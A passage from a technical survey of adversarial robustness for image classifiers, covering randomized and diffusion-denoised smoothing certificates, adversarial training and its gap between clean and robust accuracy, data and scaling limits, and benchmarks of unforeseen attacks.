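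Sampling limits the certified radius. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, we can conclude only that pA is above about 99.993%, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. With σ = 0.25, no image can have a certified radius above 0.95, however robust the classifier is. DiffPure's usual CIFAR-10 noise level corresponds to a σ of about 0.17 on this scale, so a vote could certify a radius of at most about 0.65.

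Certifying one image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. Prediction without a certificate took only 0.15 seconds on ImageNet with 100 copies, but the classifier abstained on 12% of clean images. The theorem rules out a wrong majority inside the certified radius, but an attacker there can still make the classifier abstain by pushing the vote too close to a tie for a small sample to settle.

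### From noisy training to separate denoisers

The theorem applies to any base classifier, but one trained in the standard way gives almost useless certificates. Cohen and colleagues point out that standard training does not teach a network to label noisy images, because these hardly overlap with clean ones. They therefore added noise of the same σ to the training images.

*Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) places a denoising network in front of an unchanged classifier. Smoothing a standard ImageNet classifier without a denoiser gave 12% clean accuracy and 4% certified accuracy at radius 0.5. With a denoiser, these figures rose to 60% and 33%. The denoisers that gave the best certificates had learned to preserve the classifier's answer as well as the picture, though their images contained strange artefacts. In a small test, the method also worked on four commercial image-recognition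 services whose models were secret.

MagNet's reformer also cleaned up images before classification, but it had to remove whatever the attacker had added. Salman and colleagues' denoiser only has to remove random noise that the defender adds, and the theorem accounts for the attacker's perturbation.

In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) used a published diffusion model as the denoiser and a published image classifier, without training either. They ran the denoiser once on each noisy copy, at the diffusion step whose noise level matched the smoothing noise. A single step gives a blurry picture that is mostly faithful to the original, whereas DiffPure's many small steps give a sharper picture but add false details that can change the class.

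The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet for the three methods, with the same model's clean accuracy in brackets. Each row uses the noise level that worked best at that radius.

| ℓ2 radius | Cohen and colleagues | Salman and colleagues | Carlini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% (67%) | 33% (60%) | 71.1% (82.8%) |
| 1.0 | 37% (57%) | 14% (38%) | 54.3% (77.1%) |
| 1.5 | 29% (57%) | 6% (38%) | 38.1% (77.1%) |
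| 2.0 | 19% (44%) | Not reported | 29.5% (60.0%) |
| 3.0 | 12% (44%) | Not reported | 13.1% (60.0%) |

Much of the improvement in the last column comes from better components. Carlini and colleagues' classifier had 88.6% clean accuracy before smoothing, and both it and the diffusion model were much larger than the networks in the earlier work.

### Whether training on noise is training on clean data

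Denoised smoothing is a clean-data defence in the sense that its learned parts never see attacked inputs during training. The denoiser learns from clean images and random noise. However, this is not standard training. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) notes that the denoiser still needs training even when the classifier is pretrained.

The denoiser also has to be trained at the noise levels it will face. Carlini and colleagues trained several denoisers on CIFAR-10 and measured how accurately a fixed classifier labelled the denoised images. With a denoiser trained only at σ = 0.25, accuracy was 79.0% at that level but 16.2% at σ = 0.5. With one trained only at σ = 0.5, accuracy was 60.1% at that level but 14.5% at σ = 0.25, although less noise should make the task easier. Standard diffusion training, which covers a wide range of noise levels, gave 85.5%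 at σ = 0.25 and 72.3% at σ = 0.5.

These networks are thus as fragile towards unfamiliar noise as standard classifiers are towards attacks. Smoothing works because the defender controls the noise and can train on the same kind that the model will receive. Attacked images almost never occur among clean ones, but their noisy copies do occur among noisy copies of clean images, as long as the attack is no longer than a few standard deviations of the noise. The second premise of the argument against clean-data training therefore no longer holds. The defender must still choose in advance the norm and size of attack to guard against, but does not need to know how the attacker will search.

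Training on attacked images can still help. SmoothAdv, a 2019 method, adversarially trains the base classifier before smoothing it. The table compares its CIFAR-10 results with those of two methods that train only on clean images and noise. None of the three used images from outside CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy is in brackets. The last column gives Carlini and colleagues' results with a classifier fine-tuned on denoised images.

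| ℓ2 radius | Noise only (Cohen and colleagues) | Noise and attacks (SmoothAdv) | Diffusion denoiser, fine-tuned classifier (Carlini and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 61% (77%) | 67.4% (75.6%) | 76.7% (85.9%) |
| 0.5 | 43% (66%) | 57.6% (75.6%) | 63.8% (85.9%) |
| 0.75 | 32% (66%) | 47.8% (74.8%) | 49.5% (85.9%) |
| 1.0 | 22% (66%) | 38.3% (57.4%) | 36.4% (74.5%) |

Adversarial training greatly improved on training with plain noise, but the diffusion denoiser did better at the three smaller radii and had higher clean accuracy throughout. Unlike DiffPure's original lead over adversarial training, this lead cannot disappear when someone finds a better attack. However, it is only a lead in provable accuracy, and SmoothAdv's true robust accuracy may exceed its certified accuracy by more than the denoiser's does.

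### Small radii and lower clean accuracy

More noise allows larger radii but obscures more of the image. The off-the-shelf CIFAR-10 classifier that Carlini and colleagues used labels 97.9% of clean images correctly without smoothing. With smoothing, its clean accuracy was 88.1% at σ = 0.25, 77.0% at 0.5 and 49.5% at 1.0, losses of about 10, 21 and 48 points. On ImageNet, clean accuracy fell by about 6, 12 and 29 points at the same noise levels.

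Larger images tolerate more noise because neighbouring pixels share information. Cohen and colleagues proved that doubling an image's height and width allows both σ and the certified radius to double. The larger radius does not help against an ℓ∞ attack, because the length of a fixed change to every pixel value also doubles. On ImageNet, a change of 4/255 to every value has a length of about 6.1, twice the largest radius in the table above.

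Gaussian noise naturally gives guarantees in ℓ2. Other noise distributions can give guarantees in other norms, as Salman and colleagues note, but the denoiser must then be trained on that noise. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet imply model security, describes the guarantee as covering additive perturbations. Slightly shifting or bending a picture can change its pixel values by far more than R in total, in which case the certificate does not apply.

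A certificate also shows only that the label is stable, and the label may be wrong. If an attacker altered an incoming image by less than its certified radius, say 1.16, the clean original would have received the same label. Whether that label is correct depends on the model's ordinary accuracy.

### Certified results since 2023

Later work has tried to improve certified robustness with the same noise. *DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) raised the best certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1.5 from 36.0% to 53.0% by adding a second, local round of smoothing after a diffusion denoiser. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) used the classifier's confidence to identify denoised images that no longer show their original class, then fine-tuned the classifier on the others.

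In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) choose the noise level separately for each image. An attacker could try to manipulate this choice, so they also smooth the network that makes it, and certify the smaller of the two radii. Their ImageNet model has 74.0% clean accuracy and certifies 60.6% of images at radius 0.5, 48.0% at 1.0, 33.6% at 1.5 and 17.0% at 2.0. It beats an earlier method that also varies the noise, except at radius 2.0. But when Sun and colleagues reran Carlini and colleagues' model with the noise fixed at σ = 0.5, it certified 64.4%, 52.4% and 34.8% at the first three radii and nothing at 2.0. Choosing the noise per image therefore lets one model cover a wider range of radii, but it certifies fewer images at the smaller ones. It also raises the time per certificate on CIFAR-10 from 14 to 23 seconds.

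*Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports the highest recent certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, with 84.5% at radius 0.25, 78.2% at 0.5 and 40.5% at 1.0. Its clean accuracy is 90.1%. The method uses the internal features of a pretrained network, which form approximately Gaussian clusters and are therefore closer than raw photographs to the idealised data that robustness proofs assume. On ImageNet, diffusion-based smoothing still certifies more images, but the new method is 9 to 12 times faster.

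Another approach uses a limit on how fast a network's score can change as the input moves, without noise or votes. If the score changes by at most K (the Lipschitz constant) for each unit of distance, an input with score f(x) keeps its label under any change shorter than |f(x)|/K. For an ordinary deep network, the only K that is easy to compute is the product of the layers' constants, which is usually far too large to give a useful radius. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) builds layers from orthogonal matrices, which preserve distances exactly, so K stays at 1 and the bound remains tight.

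This design fixes K at 1, so training can't reach a high score without a wide margin, as it could in the proofs about fragile networks. The certificate is also exact and doesn't require thousands of runs. Earlier networks of this kind performed poorly on ImageNet, and most had no more than 32 million parameters. Hu and colleagues trained versions with one to two billion parameters, which improved certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8 points at radius 1, and accuracy was still rising with size.

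## Why adversarial training leaves accuracy under attack below clean accuracy

RobustBench's top CIFAR-10 model was trained on attacked images throughout. It labels 93.68% of clean test images correctly but only 73.71% of attacked ones, a gap of about 20 points. A lack of exposure to attacks cannot explain that gap. Researchers have proposed other causes, including too little data, training attacks that are too weak, networks that are too small, and attacked images whose original labels are no longer correct.

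### Training on the worst case

Standard training minimises the expected loss on clean images. Mądry and colleagues put an attacker inside the expectation:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the highest loss that any allowed change δ can cause on one image. The outer minimum is taken over the parameters θ, which training adjusts to keep this worst-case loss low on average. If the worst-case loss on an image is close to zero, no allowed change to that image can fool the network, even if the attacker finds the change with an unknown algorithm. This protection covers only the kind and size of change that the defender specified in the objective.

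Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with PGD. One step of their CIFAR-10 training runs as follows:

1. Take a small batch of training images with their labels.
2. Move each image to a random point within the budget of 8/255, then run seven PGD steps of size 2/255 against the network in its current state.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked images, using the original labels.
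4. Hold the attacked images fixed and adjust the network's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers this loss.

Each image gets a new attack every time it comes up, because the network has changed since the last time. Step 4 ignores how the worst attack shifts when the parameters do. Danskin's theorem, an older result in optimisation, justifies this if the function is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly here, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily during training. The main drawback is that a training step with a ten-step attack takes about nine times as much computation as a standard one.

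### Training attacks that are too weak

Early adversarial training relied on the one-step fast gradient sign method, which needs much less computation than multi-step attacks, but networks trained this way can remain vulnerable to those attacks.

Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, describe how this failure develops. Within a few passes through the data, accuracy under the one-step attack rises sharply, sometimes above clean accuracy, while accuracy under PGD falls to nearly zero. They attacked a network that had failed in this way with single steps of different lengths. A step of 6/255 did little harm, but a step of 2/255 in the same direction caused many errors. Training had lowered the loss where the fixed-length attack landed but left it high between the clean input and that point. This is an unintended form of gradient masking.

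Wong and colleagues showed in 2020 that starting the single step from a random point can prevent the collapse. Teymourian and colleagues also vary the length of the step, so that the model can no longer lower the loss by fitting one distance.

Multi-step training attacks seem to be strong enough. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at widely separated points with nearly the same loss, so a much stronger attack would have to be rare and hard to find. Later tests support this. AutoAttack, published three years later, lowered the robust accuracy they had measured for their CIFAR-10 network by less than two points. Attacks computed on a separately trained copy were also weaker than attacks computed on the network itself, leaving 64.2% accuracy. When gradients are masked, attacks computed on a copy are often the stronger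 ones.

Croce and colleagues list AutoAttack results for several later versions of the method, all at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and without extra training images. One of these, TRADES, penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked copies of an image.

| Training method | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step attack from a random start (2020) | PreActResNet-18 | 83.3% | 43.2% |
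| PGD (2019 version) | ResNet-50 | 87.0% | 49.3% |
| TRADES (2019) | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.9% | 53.1% |
| PGD, stopped early (2020) | WideResNet-34-20 | 85.3% | 53.4% |

The networks differ in size, so the table does not isolate the effect of the training method. Even so, three years of refinements raised accuracy under attack by less than ten points from the 44% of Mądry's network, and it stayed more than 30 points below clean accuracy.

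### What attacked images change in a network

Li and Li (2024) prove in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* that training on attacks can change which features a network learns. Their simplified images consist of patches. A few patches contain a strong feature of the class, such as a cat's ears, and many contain a faint one, such as a texture that looks like noise to a person. The strong features are robust because the attacker can only weaken them, whereas it can erase the faint ones and insert those of another class.

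The network has a single hidden layer of filters, each of which scans every patch. During training, a filter becomes approximately A times the robust feature of its class plus B times the non-robust one. Both numbers start near zero, where the filters respond to the cube of their input. Early in standard training they grow at these rates:

growth of A ∝ A² · Σ α³

growth of B ∝ B² · Σ β³

Here α is the strength of the robust feature in each patch that contains it, and β is the strength of the non-robust feature in each of the other patches. In Li and Li's simulation, one patch had α = 2 and fifteen patches had β = 1, so the sums were 8 for the robust feature and 15 for the non-robust feature. B therefore grows faster than A, and its lead widens because each number's growth rate depends on its own square. Once B is large enough to classify the training images, the loss is almost zero and A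 stops growing. The network then has high clean accuracy but almost no robust accuracy.

Adversarial training begins the same way. But as B grows, the training attack removes more of the faint features from the images, until B has nothing left to learn from. Part of each strong feature survives the attack, so A keeps growing and eventually overtakes B. In the simulation, robust accuracy stayed at zero for about 150 passes through the data and then began to rise.

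The trained network in the theorem classifies almost all new images correctly under attack, which makes the gap more puzzling. But the theorem makes this easier by assuming plentiful training data and a robust feature in every image that is too strong for the attacker to remove. It also covers only two-layer networks and one-step training attacks. Li and Li saw the same shift from non-robust to robust features in experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but robust accuracy on real photographs stays far from perfect.

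Accuracy under attack may stay below clean accuracy because real networks keep some of their fragile features after adversarial training. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) built MeanSparse, an addition to adversarially trained networks, on this idea. But its gain over RobustBench's top model disappeared under an attack adapted to MeanSparse, so the gain is poor evidence that leftover fragile features cause the gap.

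### Robust learning needs more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained a CIFAR-10 network against PGD until it classified essentially all the attacked training images correctly. It then labelled about 87% of clean test images correctly, but only 47% of attacked ones. The network was large enough, and the training strong enough, to fit 50,000 attacked images, so the failure was in generalising to new ones.

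They then asked how much data robustness requires in a setting simple enough for proofs. The two classes are centred at θ* and −θ*, where θ* has length √d. Each input is its class centre plus normal noise of standard deviation σ in every coordinate. The attacker may change each coordinate by up to ε.

Suppose d = 3,072, each coordinate of θ* is +1 or −1, and σ is 4.5. A linear classifier can use a single training example, multiplied by its label, as its weights. Each weight is a signal of size 1 plus noise of size 4.5. The classifier still gets more than 99% of new clean inputs right, because the signals add up over 3,072 coordinates while the noise in the weights and the new input mostly cancels.

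Under attack, the noise in the weights doesn't cancel. As in any linear classifier, the attack can shift the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, and a weight that is mostly noise adds as much to this sum as an informative one of the same size. The average absolute weight here is about 3.7, so an attack with ε = 0.25 removes about 2,800 from an average score of 3,072, and robust accuracy falls to around 60%. Averaging ten training examples reduces the noise in the weights enough to bring robust accuracy close to 100%.

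By the same reasoning, averaging n examples in general reduces the noise in each weight to σ/√n. The attack becomes mostly harmless once ε · σ/√n is small compared with the signal of 1, which requires n to be of order ε²σ². Schmidt and colleagues let σ grow with the dimension d, in proportion to d^(1/4), which is about the largest noise at which one example still suffices for clean accuracy. Robust accuracy then requires on the order of ε²√d examples, while clean accuracy still requires only one.

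They also proved that no other method can do much better. With fewer than about ε²√d / ln d examples, any learning algorithm has an expected robust accuracy of about 50%, the same as a classifier that always gives the same answer. The limit applies to any network design and any amount of computing power.

But the amount of data needed depends heavily on the kind of data. In a second model, every coordinate is either +1 or −1, and small attacks cannot change its sign. A classifier that first rounds each coordinate to the nearer of the two values again needs only one training example. MNIST digits are almost black and white, which may be why Mądry and colleagues reached 89.3% robust accuracy on them with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. Rounding does not help in the same way with photographs, because their pixels take many intermediate values.

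We cannot use the theorem to calculate how many photographs CIFAR-10 would need, because photographs do not form two Gaussian clouds and the constants are unknown. But in experiments, as in the theorem, more training data improves robustness. Croce and colleagues list two 2020 versions of a WideResNet-70-16, one of them trained with extra images. The extra images raised robust accuracy from 57.1% to 65.9% and clean accuracy from 85.3% to 91.1%, so the gap between them narrowed by only about three points.

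### Robust accuracy can fall while training continues

Running standard training for too long usually does no harm, but Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that running adversarial training for too long lowers robust accuracy on test images. On CIFAR-10, this accuracy peaked shortly after the first planned cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100, then declined even as the loss on attacked training images continued to fall. They called this robust overfitting and found it on all four datasets they tested. The table gives robust accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks.

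| Dataset | Budget | Best during training | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The simplest remedy is to stop training when robust accuracy on held-out images is highest. With this early stopping, plain PGD training reached 56.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with the 56.6% reported for TRADES against the same attack. The TRADES result had also relied on stopping early. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%. Much of the apparent progress between 2017 and 2019 came from stopping training earlier rather than from better training objectives.

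Rice and colleagues also tried smoother learning-rate schedules, penalties on large parameters, and several ways of altering the training images. When training ran to the end, none of these did better than early stopping. Larger networks overfitted too, although their best results were higher. Adding unlabelled images produced better networks at some points in training, which fits the view that data are scarce.

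Robust overfitting accounts for about eight points of the gap between clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The early-stopped network in the table of training methods still has a 32-point gap, so most of the gap must have other causes.

### Test images far from the training images

If adversarial training mainly protects the region around each training image, test images unlike any of them should be the easiest to attack. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested this on Mądry's networks in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*. They measured the distance from each test image to its five nearest training images, using a network's internal features instead of raw pixels. The greater the distance, the more often the attack succeeded.

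The same pattern roughly held across datasets. Attacks succeeded on 37.9% of correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, 9.7% of MNIST digits and 6.4% of images in Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. CIFAR-10 also had by far the largest average distance between test and training images. Fashion-MNIST is harder to classify than MNIST, with 86.1% clean accuracy compared with 98.2%, but it was easier to defend.

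Zhang and colleagues then created images outside the protected region by reducing the contrast of the MNIST digits by 10% and making the background slightly grey. A person would hardly notice the change, and the network still classified 98.5% of the digits correctly. But the share that an attack could flip rose from 9.7% to 93.7%. Even when they cut the attacker's budget by 10% to match the lower contrast, the attack succeeded on 82.5%. They call such regions blind spots, where the network generalises well to clean inputs but is not robust to attacks.

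These altered digits are not adversarial examples themselves, and they fall outside the usual test, which attacks unaltered test images. But they show that clean accuracy can stay high after a change in the data that destroys robust accuracy. The explanation based on distance is less certain, because by Zhang and colleagues' own measure the altered digits were hardly any further from the training images than the originals. Something the measure misses must have made them vulnerable. For MNIST, one possible reason is that rounding pixels to black or white works less well on a grey background. That fits Fashion-MNIST less well, because its images have many shades of grey, yet a similar change raised the attack's success rate there from 6.4% to 62.6%.

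### When training on attacks lowers robust accuracy

With very few training examples, adversarial training can leave a model less robust than standard training. *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy* (Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang, 2023) proves this for "directed attacks", which reduce the information about the true class instead of exploiting a model's mistakes. Examples include a sticker covering part of a traffic sign, or poor light on a bird.

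In their model, one coordinate carries the class and all the others are noise. Suppose the classes lie at +6 and −6 on the informative coordinate, the 999 noise coordinates have standard deviation 1, and the training set has 50 examples. With so few examples, some direction in the noise separates the two classes in the training set by chance, by about 4.5 on each side. The classifier with the widest margin weights the informative coordinate and this noise direction in proportion to how far each separates the training examples, so the weights are 6 and 4.5.

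Now let the attacker move the informative coordinate by up to 4.5 towards the other class. Adversarial training sees the classes at +1.5 and −1.5, and the weights become 1.5 and 4.5. The classifier now relies mostly on the accident. On new attacked inputs, the real signal contributes 1.5 times its weight, while the noise has a standard deviation of 4.5:

standard training: 6 × 1.5 / 4.5 = 2 standard deviations, or about 98% robust accuracy

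adversarial training: 1.5 × 1.5 / 4.5 = 0.5 standard deviations, or about 69%

Training against an ordinary ℓ∞ attack discourages the classifier from relying on the noise coordinates, because the attack can change them as well as the true signal. A directed attack changes only the true signal, so training against it discourages the classifier from using that signal.

Clarysse and colleagues found the same effect in neural networks. In one experiment, they classified photographs of water birds and land birds under an attack that changed the lighting on the bird. Adversarial training gave lower robust accuracy than standard training when there were few training photographs, but higher when there were many. They found a similar effect when the attack placed small black masks on CIFAR-10 images. The result does not carry over to the usual CIFAR-10 test, where the attack is imperceptible and there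 are 50,000 training images, but it gives another reason why the benefit of adversarial training depends on the amount of data.

### Robustness needs larger networks

A robust classifier must keep its decision boundary outside a box of images around each photograph. It may therefore need a more complicated boundary, and so a larger network, than a classifier that only has to separate the photographs themselves. The very small networks that gave the same answer for every image after PGD training could still learn the task from clean images.

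Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a general result of this kind. Suppose a model with p parameters fits n training examples of dimension d, including the random noise in their labels. Its Lipschitz constant K, which limits how fast its output can change as the input moves, must then satisfy

K ≥ c · √(nd/p)

where c varies only slowly with the other quantities. About n parameters are enough to fit the data at all, but K is then at least of order √d, or about 55 for CIFAR-10 images. Bringing the bound down to a constant takes about nd parameters, which is d times as many. For CIFAR-10 that is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 150 million.

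The proof assumes isoperimetry, a property of Gaussian and similar data that makes a slowly changing function take nearly the same value on almost all inputs. A smooth model therefore needs many parameters to match labels that vary. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) shows that, without this assumption, the bound weakens to √(n/p), and on the order of n parameters may be enough. The original law concerned squared error, but *Does Order Matter* (2026) notes that later work has extended it to the common classification losses.

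The law gives a necessary condition, but meeting it does not make a network robust. A WideResNet-70-16 has 267 million parameters, more than the 150 million in the calculation, but versions of it still have gaps of more than 20 points between clean and robust accuracy. Larger networks did have smaller gaps among three from 2021 that Croce and colleagues list, all trained with the same 100 million generated images. From the smallest network to the largest, robust accuracy was 58.5%, 63.4% and 66.1%, while clean accuracy rose only from 87.4% to 88.7%, so the gap narrowed from 29 to 23 points.

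### How far more data and larger networks can go

More images and larger networks both help, so the natural next step is to increase them together. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, by Bartoldson and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, measured how much this can achieve. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images. The images came from seven versions of image generators, which ranged from poor to nearly realistic. They then fitted the loss with a formula, which for perfectly realistic images reads

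L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and A, B, E, α and β are constants fitted to the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data. Less realistic images increase E, so collecting more of them eventually stops helping.

The formula showed that earlier record models were too large for the amount of data they used. A network less than a third the size of the previous record model, trained on more images with the same computing budget, reached 71.6% robust accuracy, about one point higher. Bartoldson and colleagues then trained a larger network, a WideResNet-94-16, on the real images and 300 million distinct synthetic ones. It reached 73.71% robust accuracy, about three points above the previous record.

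RobustBench still ranked the model first in April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* also ranked it first in June. On the harder CIFAR-100 dataset, the top model has 75.2% clean accuracy and 42.7% robust accuracy, a gap of 32.5 points.

According to the fitted formula, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would rise slowly with further scaling and then level off near 90%. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest graphics processors of 2024. The record model used a little over 10²¹ operations, about a billion times fewer. These estimates extrapolate far beyond the data and assume existing training methods and network designs. A more efficient method could require considerably less computation.

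### Attacked images that no longer fit their labels

To find out why the curve levels off below 100%, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test images that their best model got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the team labelled the attacked versions and then the clean ones, and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions. The team members' accuracy was about 25 points lower on the attacked images than on the clean ones. Assuming that all the other attacked images would be labelled correctly, average human accuracy on the full test set would be 90.5%, close to the ceiling in the scaling formula, and GPT-4's would be 85.3%.

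Some of the attacked images no longer matched their labels. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, or 7.3% of the test set. Most of these no longer showed any clear object. In the other 39% of invalid images, the attack had produced a recognisable object of another class, and most labellers made the same mistake as the network.

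The benchmark and the min-max objective both assume that no change within the budget alters the correct label, and invalid images violate that assumption. A classifier that gave such an image its original label would be scored as robust even though it disagreed with people about what the image shows. Training may suffer too, because Bartoldson and colleagues found in preliminary tests that the attacks used during training also produce invalid images, which teach the network wrong labels.

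The study is small, and all three human labellers belonged to the team that ran it. The 90% figure also favours people in one respect, because the attacks targeted the network rather than people. But attacks on robust networks tend to alter the features that people use, so the share of invalid images may differ for other models.

If the estimate is roughly right, a gap of about ten points on this benchmark is not a defect, and trying to close it completely would be a mistake. But invalid images alone cannot explain the record model's 20-point gap. Without the 727 invalid images, its robust accuracy rises to 79.5% and its clean accuracy is at least 93.2%, which leaves a gap of at least 13.7 points on images that people can still recognise.

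## Attacks that differ from those used in training

The 73.71% robust accuracy of RobustBench's top CIFAR-10 model applies only to attacks that change no pixel value by more than 8/255. Adversarial training prepares the network for this family of attacks but not for others, so an attacker who slightly bends or tints the picture can make changes that were absent from training.

In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) trained CIFAR-10 networks against different attacks, then tested each network against all the attacks to measure how much robustness depends on the attack used in training. Nie and colleagues later compared some of these networks with DiffPure. In the table, warping is the StAdv attack and recolouring shifts the picture's colours. The last column counts an image only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

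| Trained against | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 1.0 | Warping | Recolouring | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% |
| ℓ2 | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 53.5% | 4.0% |
| Warping | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% | 5.1% | 0.0% |
| Recolouring | 93.4% | 8.5% | 3.9% | 0.0% | 65.0% | 0.0% |
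| All four, worst one each time | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% |

The network trained on a given attack withstood that attack better than the other networks did. Training on ℓ∞ or ℓ2 changes also helped against recolouring, but hardly at all against warping. One reason is that the attacks allow very different changes. An ℓ2 limit of 1.0 lets an attacker change 100 values by 0.1 each, which is about three times the ℓ∞ limit, and warping can exceed both limits.

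Training on all four attacks raised accuracy in the last column to 21.4%, but it roughly halved accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack and took about four times as long. This training protects mainly against the attacks it includes. A fifth attack, which Laidlaw and colleagues designed, reduced this network's accuracy to 1.1%.

### Source and target threat models

*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) defines the mismatch between training attacks and later attacks using two threat models. A threat model specifies, for each clean input x, the set of inputs an attacker may turn it into. The defender trains with the source threat model S, and the attacker later uses the target threat model T.

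If T(x) lies inside S(x), the worst-case loss under T cannot exceed the worst-case loss under S. The defender has foreseen this attacker, even if the attacker uses a new algorithm. If T(x) contains all of S(x) and more, the attacker is unforeseen, and a low loss under S does not guarantee a low loss under T. Certificates for changes up to a fixed norm have the same limit. In standard training, S(x) contains only x, so every attack is unforeseen.

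An attacker who can only use warping is not unforeseen in this strict sense, because they cannot make the ℓ∞ changes used in training. Dai and colleagues therefore test against an attacker who can choose between the kind of change used in training and a new kind. Most other papers call any attack unforeseen if the defender did not train on it.

### Benchmarks of unforeseen attacks

In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained 48 networks against eight attacks on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Three of the attacks limit pixel changes in the ℓ∞, ℓ2 or ℓ1 norm, where ℓ1 is the sum of the sizes of all the changes. The others warp the picture, alter its compressed JPEG form, or cover it with fog, snow or a striped texture. The attacker uses gradients to choose details such as the brightness of the snowflakes.

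To compare such different attacks, they add up a network's accuracy at six strengths of an attack, divide by the same sum for the best networks trained against that attack, and multiply by 100. A score near 100 means the network does about as well as one whose designer knew the attack. OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019), a summary of the project, warns that testing too narrow a range of strengths can reverse the conclusions. In one case, a network trained on ℓ2 changes seemed to resist warping until the warping became stronger.

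The last column of the table averages the scores for six attacks: ℓ1, warping, JPEG, fog, snow and the striped texture.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Score against ℓ∞ | Mean score, six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| ℓ∞, 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
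| ℓ2, best budget | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| ℓ∞ and ℓ2 together, best budgets | 68.4% | 81.5 | 50.9 |

Moderate ℓ∞ training tripled the mean score. Raising the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 made the network more robust to ℓ∞ changes but less robust to the other attacks. Lower clean accuracy explains only part of this decline, because between 8/255 and 32/255 clean accuracy fell by about a ninth and the mean score by a quarter. Kang and colleagues conclude that heavy ℓ∞ training fits the network to ℓ∞ changes and makes it less robust to others.

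Training on ℓ2 changes generalised better to other attacks. It substantially improved scores against every attack except fog, even warping and snow, which look nothing like ℓ2 changes. Adding ℓ∞ attacks to the training doubled the computation but raised the mean score by only 0.2.

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues expanded the benchmark in a 2023 revision of the same paper. The expanded version has nineteen attacks, and its main score is the average accuracy under eight of them. Some of the new attacks add wood grain, coloured polygons or imitation display faults to the picture. The team ran a study with human viewers to check that the pictures remained recognisable at the chosen attack strength.

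A standard ResNet-50 scored 1.6% on this test. Training on ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 raised the score to 10.0%, and training on ℓ2 changes raised it to 13.9%, but clean accuracy fell from 76.1% to about 55%. DINOv2, a large network pretrained on a huge collection of images without adversarial training, scored 27.7% with 86.1% clean accuracy. The best adversarially trained network in the main comparison scored 25.8% with 76.8% clean accuracy.

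Large-scale training on clean data therefore gave about as much protection as adversarial training here, even though the attacks used the network's own gradients. DINOv2 is also the larger network, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training. The two networks were also weak against different attacks. DINOv2 had higher accuracy under the polygon attack (46.2% versus 8.1%), while the adversarially trained network did better under the JPEG attack (52.6% versus 14.3%) and under ordinary ℓ∞ changes of 4/255 (57.1% versus 15.3%).

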